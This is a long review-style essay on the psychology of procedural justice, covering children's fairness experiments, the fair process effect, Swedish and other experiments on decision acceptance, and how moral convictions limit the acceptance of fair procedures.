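If young children already care about fair procedures, the concern may not depend much on the political culture they later learn. In *Procedural justice in children*, Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2015) gave each of 32 groups of three five-year-olds a "wheel of fortune" to divide three reward packages of unequal size. Half the groups had a wheel that gave each child an equal chance of each package, and they mostly accepted both the wheel and the result. The other groups had a biased wheel, and they often changed the rules and later told an interviewer that the wheel was unfair.

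In *Fairness as partiality aversion*, Shaw and Olson (2014) had five- to eight-year-olds allocate a single item between two other people, so that the children had no stake of their own. The children preferred spinning a fair wheel to throwing the item away, even though the wheel left one person with nothing. When the only wheel was biased, they preferred to throw the item away. In *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions*, Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2018) found that even three- and five-year-olds accept a group's decision more readily if they had a say in it.

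Engelmann and Tomasello (2019), in *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect*, concluded that children want equal respect more than equal shares. They describe an experiment in which a child and a partner always ended up with five items each. Children later gave more to a partner who had given them five of her items than to one who had taken five of theirs. This is close to the idea of status recognition, and the children were too young to know much about courts or elections.

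A simpler explanation may account for some of this. With the biased wheel, two of the three children stood to lose, and *Preschoolers consider (absent) others when choosing a distribution procedure* (2019) points out that those two may just have been stopping the third from getting more. The review *Development of Children's Procedural Fairness and Its Internal Mechanisms* (2024) also reports that children aged four to six prefer unfair procedures that favour themselves, and start to reject them only at about eight.

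Loyalty to a group may also lead children to pass over a procedure they know is fair. In *Procedural (in)justice in children*, Olivier, McCall and colleagues (2022) assigned 72 British children aged six to eight to a Yellow or a Green group that meant nothing outside the experiment. The children then chose among seven spinners, ranging from one that was certain to reward their own group to one that was certain to reward the other. Overall they favoured their own group, although the seven- and eight-year-olds mostly chose fair spinners. In a second study, the bias was slightly stronger when children chose in private.

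Cross-cultural research on children has mostly concerned how they share things, not how they decide who gets what. Schäfer et al. (2015) note that researchers have found cultural differences in sharing in children as young as three. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment* (2025) covered 535 children in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu, but it tested whether they would punish selfish sharing, not a biased procedure. There is some evidence of agreement about treatment. In *Beyond resources*, Yılmaz, Sunderarajan and colleagues asked 148 children and teenagers in India and Germany about their experiences of unfairness. The participants mentioned unfair treatment more often than unfair shares, and the answers from the two countries had much in common.

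If Shaw and Olson's experiment were repeated in other countries, the results could be hard to interpret. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Social Fairness* describes a 2015 study in which six- and seven-year-olds in the United States and South Africa tended to throw away an extra item to keep shares equal, while Ugandan children tended to hand it out anyway. A Ugandan child who chose to spin a wheel for the extra item rather than throw it away might respect fair procedure, or might only dislike waste.

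### Can shared criteria pick a rule?

The shared criteria rule out some procedures. Few people in any of these studies would be likely to accept a decision maker who insults them, ignores the facts or plainly favours the other side. But different procedures can meet all three criteria. A town deciding whether to allow a new mosque or a casino could hold a majority vote after a public hearing, or it could leave the decision to a panel of experts, a council of elders or an assembly that talks until it reaches consensus. Someone who prefers one of these needs a further reason, such as the equality of citizens, the value of expertise or respect for tradition, and people in different cultures disagree about these reasons.

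People who valued neutrality could still favor opposite procedures because they understood it differently. The children with the wheel considered a procedure impartial if it gave everyone the same chance, whatever the facts, while Lind, Tyler and Huo's students took neutrality to mean getting the facts right. A lottery is ideal by the children's standard, but it hardly counts as a way of deciding by the students' standard because it ignores the facts.

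None of these cross-national studies asked people to choose between such rules for a public decision. Rudeness was the most common cause of the disputes in Lind, Tyler and Huo's first study, and people may want something quite different from a public decision than from a personal dispute. Most of the adults in these studies were also university students. Lind, Tyler and Huo replied that their students had different values and beliefs about hierarchy. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because students in Berkeley, Osnabrück, Hong Kong and Sendai all spend years under institutions that examine them by written rules, which may make their views on procedures more alike than their views on anything else. Morris and Leung noted in 1999 that researchers had largely left Africa unstudied. Farmers or herders who settle disputes through kin or elders might share the three criteria too, but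 evidence from students can't establish that.

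## Do people accept decisions they dislike when the process was fair?

A shared sense of fair treatment is of limited use to a divided society unless it helps people accept decisions they dislike. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people accept a decision more readily when they think the process was fair, even if they wanted a different result. They call this the fair process effect. A strong effect would support Hampshire's hope, because people who can't agree about abortion could still accept the result of a fair vote, whereas with a weak effect many of them would accept it only if they won.

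### From the courtroom to the police station

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this research with simulated legal disputes, which they described in a 1975 book. They distinguished process control, which is control over presenting the evidence, from decision control, which is control over the verdict. Their main finding, according to Ramona Bobocel and Leanne Gosse's history of the field, *Procedural justice*, was that disputants preferred procedures that let them present their own case, and thought them fairer, even when a judge kept the final decision. Disputants therefore preferred the American adversary trial to the European inquisitorial one, although the judge decides in both. The psychologist Robert Folger renamed process control "voice" in 1977, and he and his colleagues coined the term "fair process effect" in 1979.

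Gerald Leventhal studied how people allocate rewards, not how courts settle disputes, and in 1980 he proposed a longer list of criteria. He suggested that people think a procedure is fair if it meets six conditions:

- consistency across people and over time
- freedom from the decision maker's self-interest and prejudices
- accurate information
- a way to correct mistakes
- attention to the concerns of everyone affected
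- compatibility with the moral and ethical values of the person judging it

Leventhal had little evidence for the list at the time, though later experiments supported several of the criteria. The last criterion makes it harder to separate procedures from values. If people judge a procedure partly by their own ethics, those with different ethics may disagree about whether it is fair, even when they agree on the other five criteria.

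In *What is procedural justice?*, Tom Tyler tested both sets of ideas using 1984 telephone interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had called the police, been to court or been stopped by the police in the previous year. He asked them how fair the procedure had been, then worked out how much each criterion contributed to their answers when he considered all the criteria together.

| Criterion | What Tyler asked about | Weight |
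|---|---|---|
| Effort to be fair | How hard the police or judge had tried to be fair | 0.30 |
| Honesty | Whether officials had lied or done anything improper | 0.23 |
| Ethicality | Whether they had been polite and shown concern for the person's rights | 0.21 |
| Representation | The chance to state one's case and influence the decision | 0.17 |
| Quality of the decision | Whether they had the information they needed and brought the problem into the open | 0.17 |
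| Correctability | Whether the person knew of an agency that took complaints | 0.14 |
| Lack of bias | Whether race, sex, age or the like had affected the treatment or result | 0.07 |

Consistency, which earlier researchers had found to be the most important of Leventhal's criteria, made no significant difference. Tyler suggested that people rarely know enough about other cases to compare them with their own. The three factors with the largest weights concern officials' motives and manners, although "effort to be fair" is so close in meaning to "fair" that its high weight isn't surprising. In disputes between two parties, representation mattered most, as Thibaut and Walker would have expected.

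Fairness also seemed to matter more than winning. Tyler tried to predict how satisfied people were and how they felt about the police and courts. Judgments about the fairness of the process and the result explained, on average, 24% of the variation that other factors, including how favorable the outcome was, left unexplained. Those other factors added only about 1% after he accounted for fairness.

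### A better result or a sign of respect?

Thibaut, Walker and Leventhal all assumed that people want fair procedures because these lead to fair results. On this instrumental account, disputants value the chance to present evidence because it gives them some indirect influence over the verdict. Lind and Tyler proposed a different explanation, which they called the group-value model in 1988. They argued that people look to a procedure for signs of their standing, so they can value a hearing even if it doesn't change the result. Lind and Tyler thought both motives were probably at work in the same situations.

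The difference matters when people disagree about values. Suppose a religious minority loses one vote after another. If the instrumental account is right, members of the minority will stop caring about the vote, because it never gets them what they want. If the group-value model is right, they may keep accepting the results as long as the majority listens to them and treats them as full members. But this depends on whether they want to belong to the group.

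Lind and Tyler, the psychologists most associated with the fair process effect, also predicted that process would matter more than outcomes for loyalty to an institution, but less for satisfaction with a single decision. Tyler's Chicago data fit this prediction. For people's satisfaction with their outcome, the fairness of the result had a weight of 0.44 and the fairness of the process 0.33. For their views of the authorities, process had an average weight of 0.43 and the result 0.23.

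### When the outcome is bad

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 samples of people reacting to events such as layoffs, arbitration hearings and exam results, including samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. In the most common pattern, the fairness of the process made the most difference when the outcome was bad, and people reacted worst when the process was also unfair. People have less reason to examine a procedure that gave them what they wanted.

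In one of the reviewed experiments, 102 students did a clerical task for pay. The experimenter paid some of them less than their work deserved, based the pay on sound information for only some, and treated some more considerately than others. Students stole the most money when both the pay and the process were unfair.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld also describe a study of a manufacturing plant that had frozen pay for a year. Half of the employees in the study attended workshops where they learned that senior managers had considered employees' concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Employees who suffered more from the freeze trusted the company less, but only if they had not attended the workshops. Both accounts of why process matters can explain this. The workshops may have persuaded employees that the company would pay them better in future, or made them feel respected. The managers had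 decided on the freeze in the same way for everybody, so the workshops changed only what employees knew or believed about the process.

Fair procedures may matter less to winners than to losers because winners are already so pleased, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In a simulated trial from 1978, students played company presidents whose firms were in court. Winners who had to share a court-appointed lawyer with the other side still gave an average rating of 8.83 out of 9 on one measure, so a fairer process could hardly have raised their score. Losers under the same arrangement gave 1.45. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that fairness also mattered less to winners on other measures where they had plenty of room to go higher, including one on which they averaged 5.25.

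The size of the effect is harder to judge. Brockner and Wiesenfeld chose not to calculate an average because the studies measured such different things, from theft to trust in management. They listed a study as supporting the pattern if it showed the pattern on just one important measure. In one such study, of workers disciplined by their supervisors, only 5 of 18 possible tests were significant. They acknowledged that several other studies found no such pattern or the reverse. Most of the 45 samples involved people reacting to their own pay, job, grade or court case, and people may react differently to a law that applies to everyone.

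### Separating a procedure from how fair it seems

Some researchers concluded from this work that governments could get citizens to accept difficult decisions by making them fairly. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) doubted this in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. They pointed out that researchers often used "procedure" to mean how fair people thought a process was, not how an authority had actually made the decision. They surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness in 2009 and found only 52 that reported experiments on actual procedures, of which only three looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

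Esaiasson and colleagues' own model distinguishes the actual procedure, its perceived fairness, outcome favorability and acceptance. A better procedure can increase acceptance by making the process seem fairer. A favorable outcome can increase acceptance directly, because people like the decision, and also by making the process seem fairer. To measure these effects, the researchers needed experiments in which they varied the procedure, knew who had got the result they wanted, and asked about both fairness and acceptance.

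For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station and asked them to imagine that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from its schools. Participants first said whether they supported a ban, and then read that experts, local politicians or citizens in a referendum could make the decision. Next they learned the decision and who had made it, which in this comparison was either the experts or the citizens. Finally, they rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

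| Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts, on perceived fairness | 0.285 |
| Preferred outcome, on perceived fairness | 0.196 |
| Perceived fairness, on acceptance | 0.378 |
| Referendum instead of experts, directly on acceptance | −0.011 |
| Preferred outcome, directly on acceptance | 0.323 |

All scales run from 0 to 1, so an estimate of 0.378 means that acceptance is 0.378 higher at the highest possible fairness rating than at the lowest, all else being equal.

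Getting the preferred result increased acceptance about four times as much as holding a referendum did. On the seven-point scale that participants used, the result added nearly two and a half points and the referendum a little over half a point. Each total is the direct effect on acceptance plus the indirect effect through perceived fairness. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and multiplying this by 0.378, the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, gives an indirect effect of 0.108. Adding the direct effect of −0.011, which was too small to distinguish from zero, gives 0.097. For the outcome, the indirect effect is 0.196 × 0.378, or 0.074, and the direct effect is 0.323, which makes 0.397.

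Esaiasson and colleagues made 27 such comparisons from twelve rounds of data collection, and some of the comparisons shared participants. In nine of the comparisons, the decision was real. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The students discussed the choice for about twenty minutes, then the class reached a decision by a procedure the researchers had assigned at random.

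The outcome had a significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 comparisons, and the procedure in only seven. The outcome's effect was more than twice as large as the procedure's in every comparison except one, in which the experimenters made some classes vote again to help the side that had lost the first vote. Cheating of this kind mattered more than most of the subtler differences in procedure, such as whether students voted openly or in secret.

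The outcome also mattered less when the decision was real, though it still mattered more than the procedure. When students only imagined the choice between charity and a party, getting their way raised acceptance by just over 0.5. In classes that made the choice for real, it raised acceptance by between 0.11 and 0.36. People may find it easier to accept a loss than they expect, at least when the loss is a party and the winners are their classmates.

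Most of the participants were high-school students, so the researchers repeated the test on 1,001 people from a random sample of Swedish adults. This time the issue was a local ban on begging, which was then a national controversy. Participants thought a referendum was fairer than a decision by the local council, but using one had a total effect on acceptance of only 0.024, which was not significant, compared with 0.416 for the outcome.

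### Why perceived fairness can mislead

Suppose every town in a country uses the same procedure to decide a question. People who like their town's decision will tend to rate the process as fair and accept the result, while people who dislike it will tend to do neither. A survey would find a close link between perceived fairness and acceptance, even though no town had a fairer procedure than any other. A researcher who assumed that perceived fairness caused the acceptance might overestimate how much better procedures would increase it.

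This is how earlier studies could overstate the effect of procedures. In the Swedish data, perceived fairness was related to acceptance in all 27 comparisons, with estimates from 0.27 to 0.61. But changing the actual procedure raised perceived fairness by at most 0.285, in the first experiment, and had no significant effect on it in eight comparisons. Letting students discuss the question before experts decided it raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. Outcome favorability affected perceived fairness in 25 of the 27 comparisons, often at least as much as the procedure did.

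Tyler's Chicago study is open to the same criticism, because he asked people about fairness after they knew how their case had ended. He took the outcome into account, and it was only moderately related to perceived fairness (an average correlation of 0.34), but he acknowledged that his correlational data couldn't establish causation. Even the Swedish estimates may overstate the effect of perceived fairness. Esaiasson and colleagues assumed that it leads to acceptance, but people may also judge a process fair because they have already accepted the result.

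If people respond to how fair a process seems, an authority could try to make it look fairer without changing it. Esaiasson and colleagues cite the psychologist Robert MacCoun's warning that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation. Even if the workshops at the manufacturing plant were honest, dishonest ones might have worked just as well.

### Compared with what?

Procedures may still matter despite the Swedish results, because nearly all of the alternatives tested were respectable ones, such as a referendum, an elected council or a panel of experts. People may accept all of these while rejecting a decision by a corrupt official. The experiments also mostly varied who decided or how they voted. Tyler's respondents cared most about whether officials were honest, polite and trying to be fair, which is easier to show to one person at a police station than to a million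 people affected by a tax. This may be why Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign of Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, in which process matters more to people with bad outcomes.

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argued that researchers had used the wrong standard by expecting a fair procedure to make losers as happy as winners. Losers will nearly always be less happy, so they thought it more useful to compare a procedure with the way governments usually decide, through elected representatives. In all twelve of their experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants in total, people thought a process that involved citizens was fairer than one that left the decision to representatives, even when the outcome was unfavorable. One of the issues was whether to open a local reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees, which losers probably cared about.

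This is good evidence that participation makes a decision seem fairer to the people who lose. It is weaker evidence that they will accept the decision, because seeing it as fair is only one step toward accepting it. The two teams' results are compatible, since people in the begging experiment also thought the referendum was fairer than the council's decision but were hardly more willing to accept the outcome.

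Kim, Nam and colleagues found a similar benefit outside Europe. In *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making* (2026), they asked 2,083 South Korean adults about building a public park and merging local schools. Some read that the local government had consulted a citizens' forum, and others that it had decided without public participation. Both supporters and opponents of each policy thought the decision more legitimate, fair and appropriate when there had been a forum. But the benefit was much larger among people who distrusted political elites, and minimal among those who didn't. This gives some reason to doubt that there is a procedure everybody values.

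Kim and colleagues chose not to measure acceptance, because it is hard to know from an imaginary case whether someone would really comply. Germann et al. (2022) measured it in *Scaling Up*, using a survey experiment in Ireland on mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary citizens who meet to deliberate on an issue. Involving a mini-public made people more willing to accept decisions they disliked, but mainly when its recommendation became law. The benefit to perceived fairness was smaller when parliament or the voters overruled the mini-public, so people seem to want such a body to have some effect on the decision.

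Other experiments support the Swedish team's finding. Arnesen, in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, found that people thought a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while having influence over it generally made no difference. Recent studies of artificial intelligence had similar results. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, asked people to judge how a university had allocated topics, and varied whether an AI or a human had done it. People's judgments depended on whether the allocation was favorable, not on who had made it. Pfeuffer, who worked on that study, also worked on an experiment in which 929 people judged an AI's decisions about sharing out resources. The experiment varied how much the AI revealed about its reasoning, but a favorable outcome was still the best single predictor of whether people accepted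 the decision and thought it fair.

Fair process may matter more in personal encounters. *General Views and Encounter Specific Information* (2026), an experiment with descriptions of police encounters, found that the officer's behaviour affected how fair people thought the encounter was, most of all among those who started with a poor opinion of the police. If they carry that impression into later encounters, fair treatment could build trust over time. Esaiasson and colleagues allow for this, and say that their findings concern the acceptance of particular policies. A government that holds a fair vote this year might get little credit from the losers and still find it easier to govern them ten years later, but experiments that last half an hour can't test this.

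### Accepting a result and choosing a procedure

In most of these studies, someone else had already chosen the procedure, and the researchers asked people how they felt about it or its result. The Swedish participants, for example, read about three ways to settle the question of religious symbols, and the researchers picked one for them. Thibaut and Walker studied which procedure disputants preferred, but only in legal disputes, where everyone expects a judge to decide.

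A person may accept a council's decision but wish there had been a referendum, and two people who accept it may disagree about what should replace the council. People can also agree to hold a referendum and then refuse to accept its result. Even the weak effect of procedures in Sweden is ambiguous. It could mean that people regard referendums, councils and experts as equally legitimate, or that they don't much care who decides as long as they get the right answer. If the second explanation is right, people might agree to almost any decent procedure until they found out which one was likely to favour their side.

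Mattie McGrath campaigned for the losing side in Ireland's abortion referendum and accepted the result. His acceptance doesn't show whether he would have chosen a referendum over a parliamentary vote he expected to win.

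## When does moral conviction override a fair procedure?

Much of the research on fair process concerns people's own pay, jobs or court cases, but many of Ireland's No voters had a different kind of stake, because they thought the new abortion law was wrong. Psychologists call an attitude a moral conviction when the person holding it sees it as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convention. Since 2001 the social psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues have argued that moral convictions limit the fair process effect. If they are right, fair procedures work worst in the disputes Hampshire hoped they would settle.

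### How a moral conviction differs from a strong opinion

Researchers identify moral convictions by asking people about them. People usually rate from 1 to 5 how much their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", and often also how much those feelings rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*).

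The researchers don't decide in advance which issues are moral, because people differ on this. Luttrell and Togans (2021) give the example of two people who are against eating meat, one because he thinks producing it is immoral and the other because he doesn't like the taste. Even abortion was not a moral issue for 31% of Americans in a survey cited by Skitka and colleagues.

People can also hold strong opinions that aren't moral. A shopkeeper may care a great deal about a parking rule, and be certain of his view, without thinking that those who disagree are doing wrong. Across 21 issues in three studies, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid everywhere (0.44). People don't expect conventions to apply everywhere. Americans, for example, think it is wrong to drive on the left in the United States,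 but they don't mind the British doing it. A vote could change which side of the road is correct, but people tend to treat their moral convictions much like facts, which few think a vote can change.

Someone might answer "very much" to these questions just to show how strongly they feel. Many studies therefore also measure how important, certain or extreme an attitude is, and check whether moral conviction has an effect beyond these.

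### Trials in which the reader knows the answer

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, first asked 61 American undergraduates what justice requires of a criminal trial. The students strongly agreed that courts must convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, averaging above 7 out of 9 on every such statement. They were neutral (5.08) about letting some guilty people go free because nobody could prove their guilt. Like Rawls, they thought a trial had an independent standard of success, but they were much less attached to the safeguards that sometimes prevent a court from meeting it.

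Another 136 undergraduates read a newspaper account of the murder of a young married couple. In some versions the suspect was clearly guilty, because he had boasted to friends about the crime without the police finding out. In others he was clearly innocent, and in the rest people who knew the case disagreed about his guilt. The detective either told the truth or lied about an informer to get a search warrant, and the court either convicted or acquitted the suspect.

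When readers knew whether the suspect was guilty, the detective's lie did not significantly affect how fair they thought the verdict was. Their ratings depended instead on whether the verdict was correct, which explained 41% of the variation. When guilt was unclear, readers thought a conviction and an acquittal were about equally fair. They rated the verdict as fairer after an honest investigation (1.04 on a scale from −4 to 4) than after a dishonest one (−0.41), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

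A lying detective may be too mild a violation to matter much, so Skitka and Houston used a more extreme one in a second experiment with 123 students. In some versions, a court convicted the suspect and sentenced him to death. In others, a victim's father shot him outside the courthouse before the trial. Students who knew he was guilty rated his death about equally fair either way, and those who knew he was innocent rated it about equally unfair. The trial made his death seem significantly fairer only when his guilt was unclear (0.35 with a trial, −1.29 without).

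Students still noticed the procedure. In the first experiment, the detective's conduct explained 17% of the variation in how fair they thought the process was, slightly more than the 14% explained by the match between guilt and verdict. In the second, students rated the trial as a fairer procedure than the shooting overall, though the gap was small (0.30 against −0.23), and there was no sign that it depended on the man's guilt. Skitka and Houston had predicted that students would see the two procedures as equally fair if he was guilty. Each version of the second experiment had only about 20 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of procedure on how fair the death seemed.

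The students' knowledge of who committed the crime may explain these results better than moral conviction does. Students who value a trial only for its accuracy, as instrumentalists do, have little use for one when they already know who is guilty. Nobody has this kind of knowledge about abortion, though people with strong moral convictions may feel as if they do.

Skitka and colleagues describe a later experiment by Christopher Bauman and Skitka that avoids this problem. Some participants had a say in how their group divided a donation to a charity, and others did not. The charity's aims either matched or opposed the participant's view on abortion. Having a say made the process seem fairer, but not the choice of charity. Among participants with strong moral convictions about abortion, only the charity's aims affected how fair the decision seemed.

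### Reactions to real decisions

In *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, Skitka (2002) studied reactions to the Supreme Court and to a state referendum. Having moral convictions about abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people thought these institutions were, as long as the institutions posed no obvious threat to their position. When there was a possible threat, the strength of people's convictions, rather than how fair they had previously thought the institution was, predicted how fair they thought the process and the result were and whether they accepted the decision.

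Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen found something similar in the case of Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose mother drowned while trying to reach Florida. His father in Cuba and his relatives in Miami both wanted custody. In 2000, after months of negotiation, federal officials took him from the relatives' home by force, and he later returned to Cuba with his father. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a national sample several weeks before the raid, just after it, and again on the day he went home. According to Skitka and Houston's account of the study, the strength of people's moral convictions about the case best predicted how fair they later thought the process was and whether they accepted the decision. Adding their earlier views of how fairly the government was handling the case did not significantly improve the prediction.

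In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld states' right to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) compared people's reactions to the ruling with their earlier views of the Court. They report that moral conviction about assisted suicide was the strongest predictor of whether people thought the decision fair and accepted it, ahead of how legitimate they had thought the Court was. Opponents with strong moral convictions thought the ruling was unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong convictions thought it was fair and binding. The effect did not depend on whether people also held their view as a religious conviction. A study of the Court's ruling in favour of same-sex marriage replicated the result.

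Unlike the students who read about a murder, these people already had their convictions, and the decisions were real. But the researchers couldn't assign convictions at random, and everyone in the assisted-suicide study reacted to the same procedure, so the study can't show whether those opponents would have found the same result easier to accept from a referendum.

A decision that violates someone's moral convictions may also affect how they behave in unrelated matters. In an experiment in *Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008), participants read about a trial and filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They were more likely to steal the pen if the verdict went against their moral convictions than if it supported them.

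### Override or outweigh?

Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler re-examined this evidence in 2008 and questioned whether moral convictions really override procedural fairness. Skitka and Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) that they do. They wrote that when people have strong moral convictions about an outcome, what they thought of the procedure before the decision has "surprisingly little or no effect" on whether they accept the decision or think the outcome fair. They defended their way of analysing the data, but conceded that earlier views of a procedure's fairness sometimes predict later ones, even among people with such convictions.

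The results depend heavily on when researchers measure fairness. Tyler asked his Chicago respondents after they knew the result, which can make procedures look more important than they are. Asking beforehand can make them look less important than they are. For example, someone who thought in early 2000 that the government was handling Elián's case fairly had not yet seen armed officers take him from a house before dawn. If that person later called the process unfair, they may have been judging the raid and not just the outcome.

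Experiments that vary the procedure are a better guide, and they suggest that each side is partly right. Moral conviction, or something like it, greatly reduces the effect of a fair procedure on how fair people think the outcome is, but people still recognise a better procedure. The students still thought a trial was fairer than a shooting, and participants still thought it fairer to have a say in the donation. Skitka and colleagues' statement that people tolerate "nearly any means" to reach a morally preferred end is therefore too strong as a summary of these experiments.

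The contrast between moral and other disputes may also be smaller than this research suggests. In Esaiasson and colleagues' Swedish experiments, the outcome affected acceptance of the decision far more than the procedure did, even when students were choosing between a charity and a class party. Where a procedure already has little effect on acceptance, moral conviction can't reduce that effect much.

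Nearly all these studies measured moral convictions about outcomes, but people can have moral convictions about procedures too. Someone may think both that abortion is wrong and that defying a fair vote is wrong. Mattie McGrath could have accepted the Irish result because of a moral conviction about procedure. Convictions of this kind might strengthen a procedure instead of weakening it.

### Flaws, sides and anger

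Mullen and Skitka (2006), in *Exploring the psychological underpinnings of the moral mandate effect*, tested three explanations for why people with moral convictions judge a procedure by its result. The first is that they look for flaws in the procedure when they dislike the result. The second is that they identify with people who share their view and think it fair for that side to do well. The third is that a result they consider wrong makes them angry, and the anger affects how they judge both the result and the procedure.

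Mullen and Skitka reported that the two studies supported the anger explanation. If it is correct, fixing a procedure's flaws may do little to win over people who lose a moral dispute, since the flaws were not the main cause of their complaint. Waiting might do more, if the anger fades. However, people may also become angry because they judge the decision unfair, and measuring both anger and judgments of fairness after the decision makes it hard to tell which came first.

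Anger at a result also can't explain why people would disagree about a procedure before there is any result.

### Devising a procedure for a moral dispute

The most directly relevant experiment is the fourth study in *Moral Conviction: Another Contributor to Attitude Strength or Something More?*, which Skitka, Bauman and Edward Sargis published in 2005. Participants had to choose a procedure themselves, whereas people in the other studies reacted to one that someone else had chosen.

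Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the plan for the experiment. College students would meet in small groups whose members either agreed or disagreed about an issue. Each group would have to find a fair procedure for deciding the issue, but would not have to decide it. Depending on the group, the issue would be one on which members had moral convictions, strong but non-moral attitudes, or no moral conviction.

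The discussion would end when the members unanimously chose a procedure that each of them would accept as binding, unanimously declared that they would never agree on one, or reached the planned one-hour limit. The researchers planned to record whether the group found a procedure, what the members thought of the discussion and of each other, and whether their attitudes became more extreme.

Groups divided over a moral issue found it harder to agree on a procedure than groups divided over other issues, and showed less goodwill and cooperation. Moral conviction had an effect beyond that of attitude strength. In the same article, people wanted more social distance from those who disagreed with them on an issue they saw as moral, and sat farther away from them.

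This is evidence against the simplest form of Hampshire's hope. The students had not lost a decision that they might resent, and nobody asked them to give up their views. They only had to say how the issue should be decided, and disagreement about the issue still made this harder. A group divided over a strong but non-moral preference found the same task easier, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the result.

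The difficulty has at least two possible explanations. Students may have rejected procedures that they expected to favour the other side, which is easier to predict for a familiar controversy such as abortion than for an obscure local rule. If so, a group might agree if it could find a procedure whose result nobody could predict. Or students may have thought that no procedure had the right to decide the matter, because any fair procedure could produce the wrong answer. In that case, the unpredictable result would be part of what they objected to.

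A national survey of 727 American adults gives some support to the second reason. Among both supporters and opponents of assisted suicide, people with stronger moral convictions about the issue had less trust in the Supreme Court to decide it correctly. If they had only expected the Court to favour one side, that side should have trusted it more. But the relationship was weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.10), and more religious people trusted the Court slightly more.

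The grant plan also included a follow-up in which people would rate the groups' procedures without knowing which issue they were for. If these outsiders judged a procedure fair, the trouble would lie in applying it to a moral issue. That would be a small version of the gap Prothro and Grigg found between abstract principles and particular cases.

The task was in some ways harder than real politics. One stubborn member could prevent agreement, whereas most countries don't require unanimity to adopt a constitution. Students could also fail without consequences, but a country that can't agree how to decide its abortion law still has an abortion law in the meantime. The task may also have been too easy, because people who argue about a real procedure may be more morally committed than the average student. Skitka and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 39,085 cases, which found that people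 with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote or become activists.

One experiment with students is weak evidence for a general rule about constitutions. Skitka and colleagues' 2021 review reports a replication of the Supreme Court study but none of the student experiment. The review does describe related evidence from economic games that researchers adapted to represent political disputes. Players who saw the issue as moral bargained more aggressively with opponents and compromised less.

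Groups can sometimes overcome moral disagreement directly, however. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two large experiments in which small groups were asked to agree on how acceptable various controversial actions were. Participants who held moderate views with high confidence helped their groups reach consensus, apparently by acting as mediators. The groups had to agree on a rating, not a procedure, and it is easier to compromise on a scale than between a referendum and a court. Still, the result suggests that a group's membership matters. Confident moderates might also help a divided group choose a procedure, but they could be scarce on an issue where most people see one side as simply right.

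### How an issue becomes moral

Moral conviction about an issue can grow or fade, so agreement on a procedure may depend partly on when people try to reach it. Over the past 50 to 60 years, smoking has gone from a matter of taste to an increasingly moral issue. Skitka and colleagues note that the first restrictions on abortion in the United States came from concerns about medical licensing and from doctors who wanted to limit competition from midwives and homeopaths, not from moral objections.

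Psychologists call this change moralization, and the review describes several attempts to observe it. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues followed students on a psychology course that emphasised animal welfare and two community samples that watched videos of animals suffering in meat production. People came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue when they felt more disgust or guilt, recognised more harm, and connected meat with moral beliefs they already held. Some reacted against the message and came to see it as less of a moral issue.

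Strengthening people's moral conviction about abortion seems to take less persuasion. In an experiment by Daniel Wisneski and Skitka, participants saw pictures of aborted fetuses, unrelated disgusting pictures or ordinary ones such as office furniture. Only the pictures of fetuses strengthened moral conviction about abortion, and only when they stayed on screen long enough for participants to notice what they showed. Disgust, rather than beliefs about harm, accounted for the effect.

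Skitka and colleagues suggest that moral conviction grows faster when people already recognise that an issue can be moral. Someone who sees eating meat as a matter of taste must first recognise that it could be a moral issue, which takes argument and time. Most people already know that others see abortion as a moral issue, so a brief shock can be enough to strengthen a weak conviction. A group might therefore agree on a procedure while its members see an issue as practical, and one vivid campaign could later strain that agreement.

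Researchers know much less about how a conviction weakens. Some evidence suggests that moral convictions are weaker when they conflict with people's financial interests. Moral arguments for the other side also seem to persuade people with moral convictions more than practical arguments do. Luttrell and Togans found that moralized attitudes were more stable over time overall, but that the effect varied by topic. Nobody seems to have tested whether weakening people's moral conviction about an issue helps them agree on a procedure for deciding it.

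## Do winners and losers judge the same procedure alike?

Skitka's Supreme Court studies followed people through a single ruling. Elections allow a larger test because they make millions of people winners or losers under the same rules, and the two sides may switch places a few years later. If people judged an election only by how officials ran it, winners and losers should rate its fairness similarly. Political scientists call the difference in trust or perceived fairness between the two sides the winner-loser gap.

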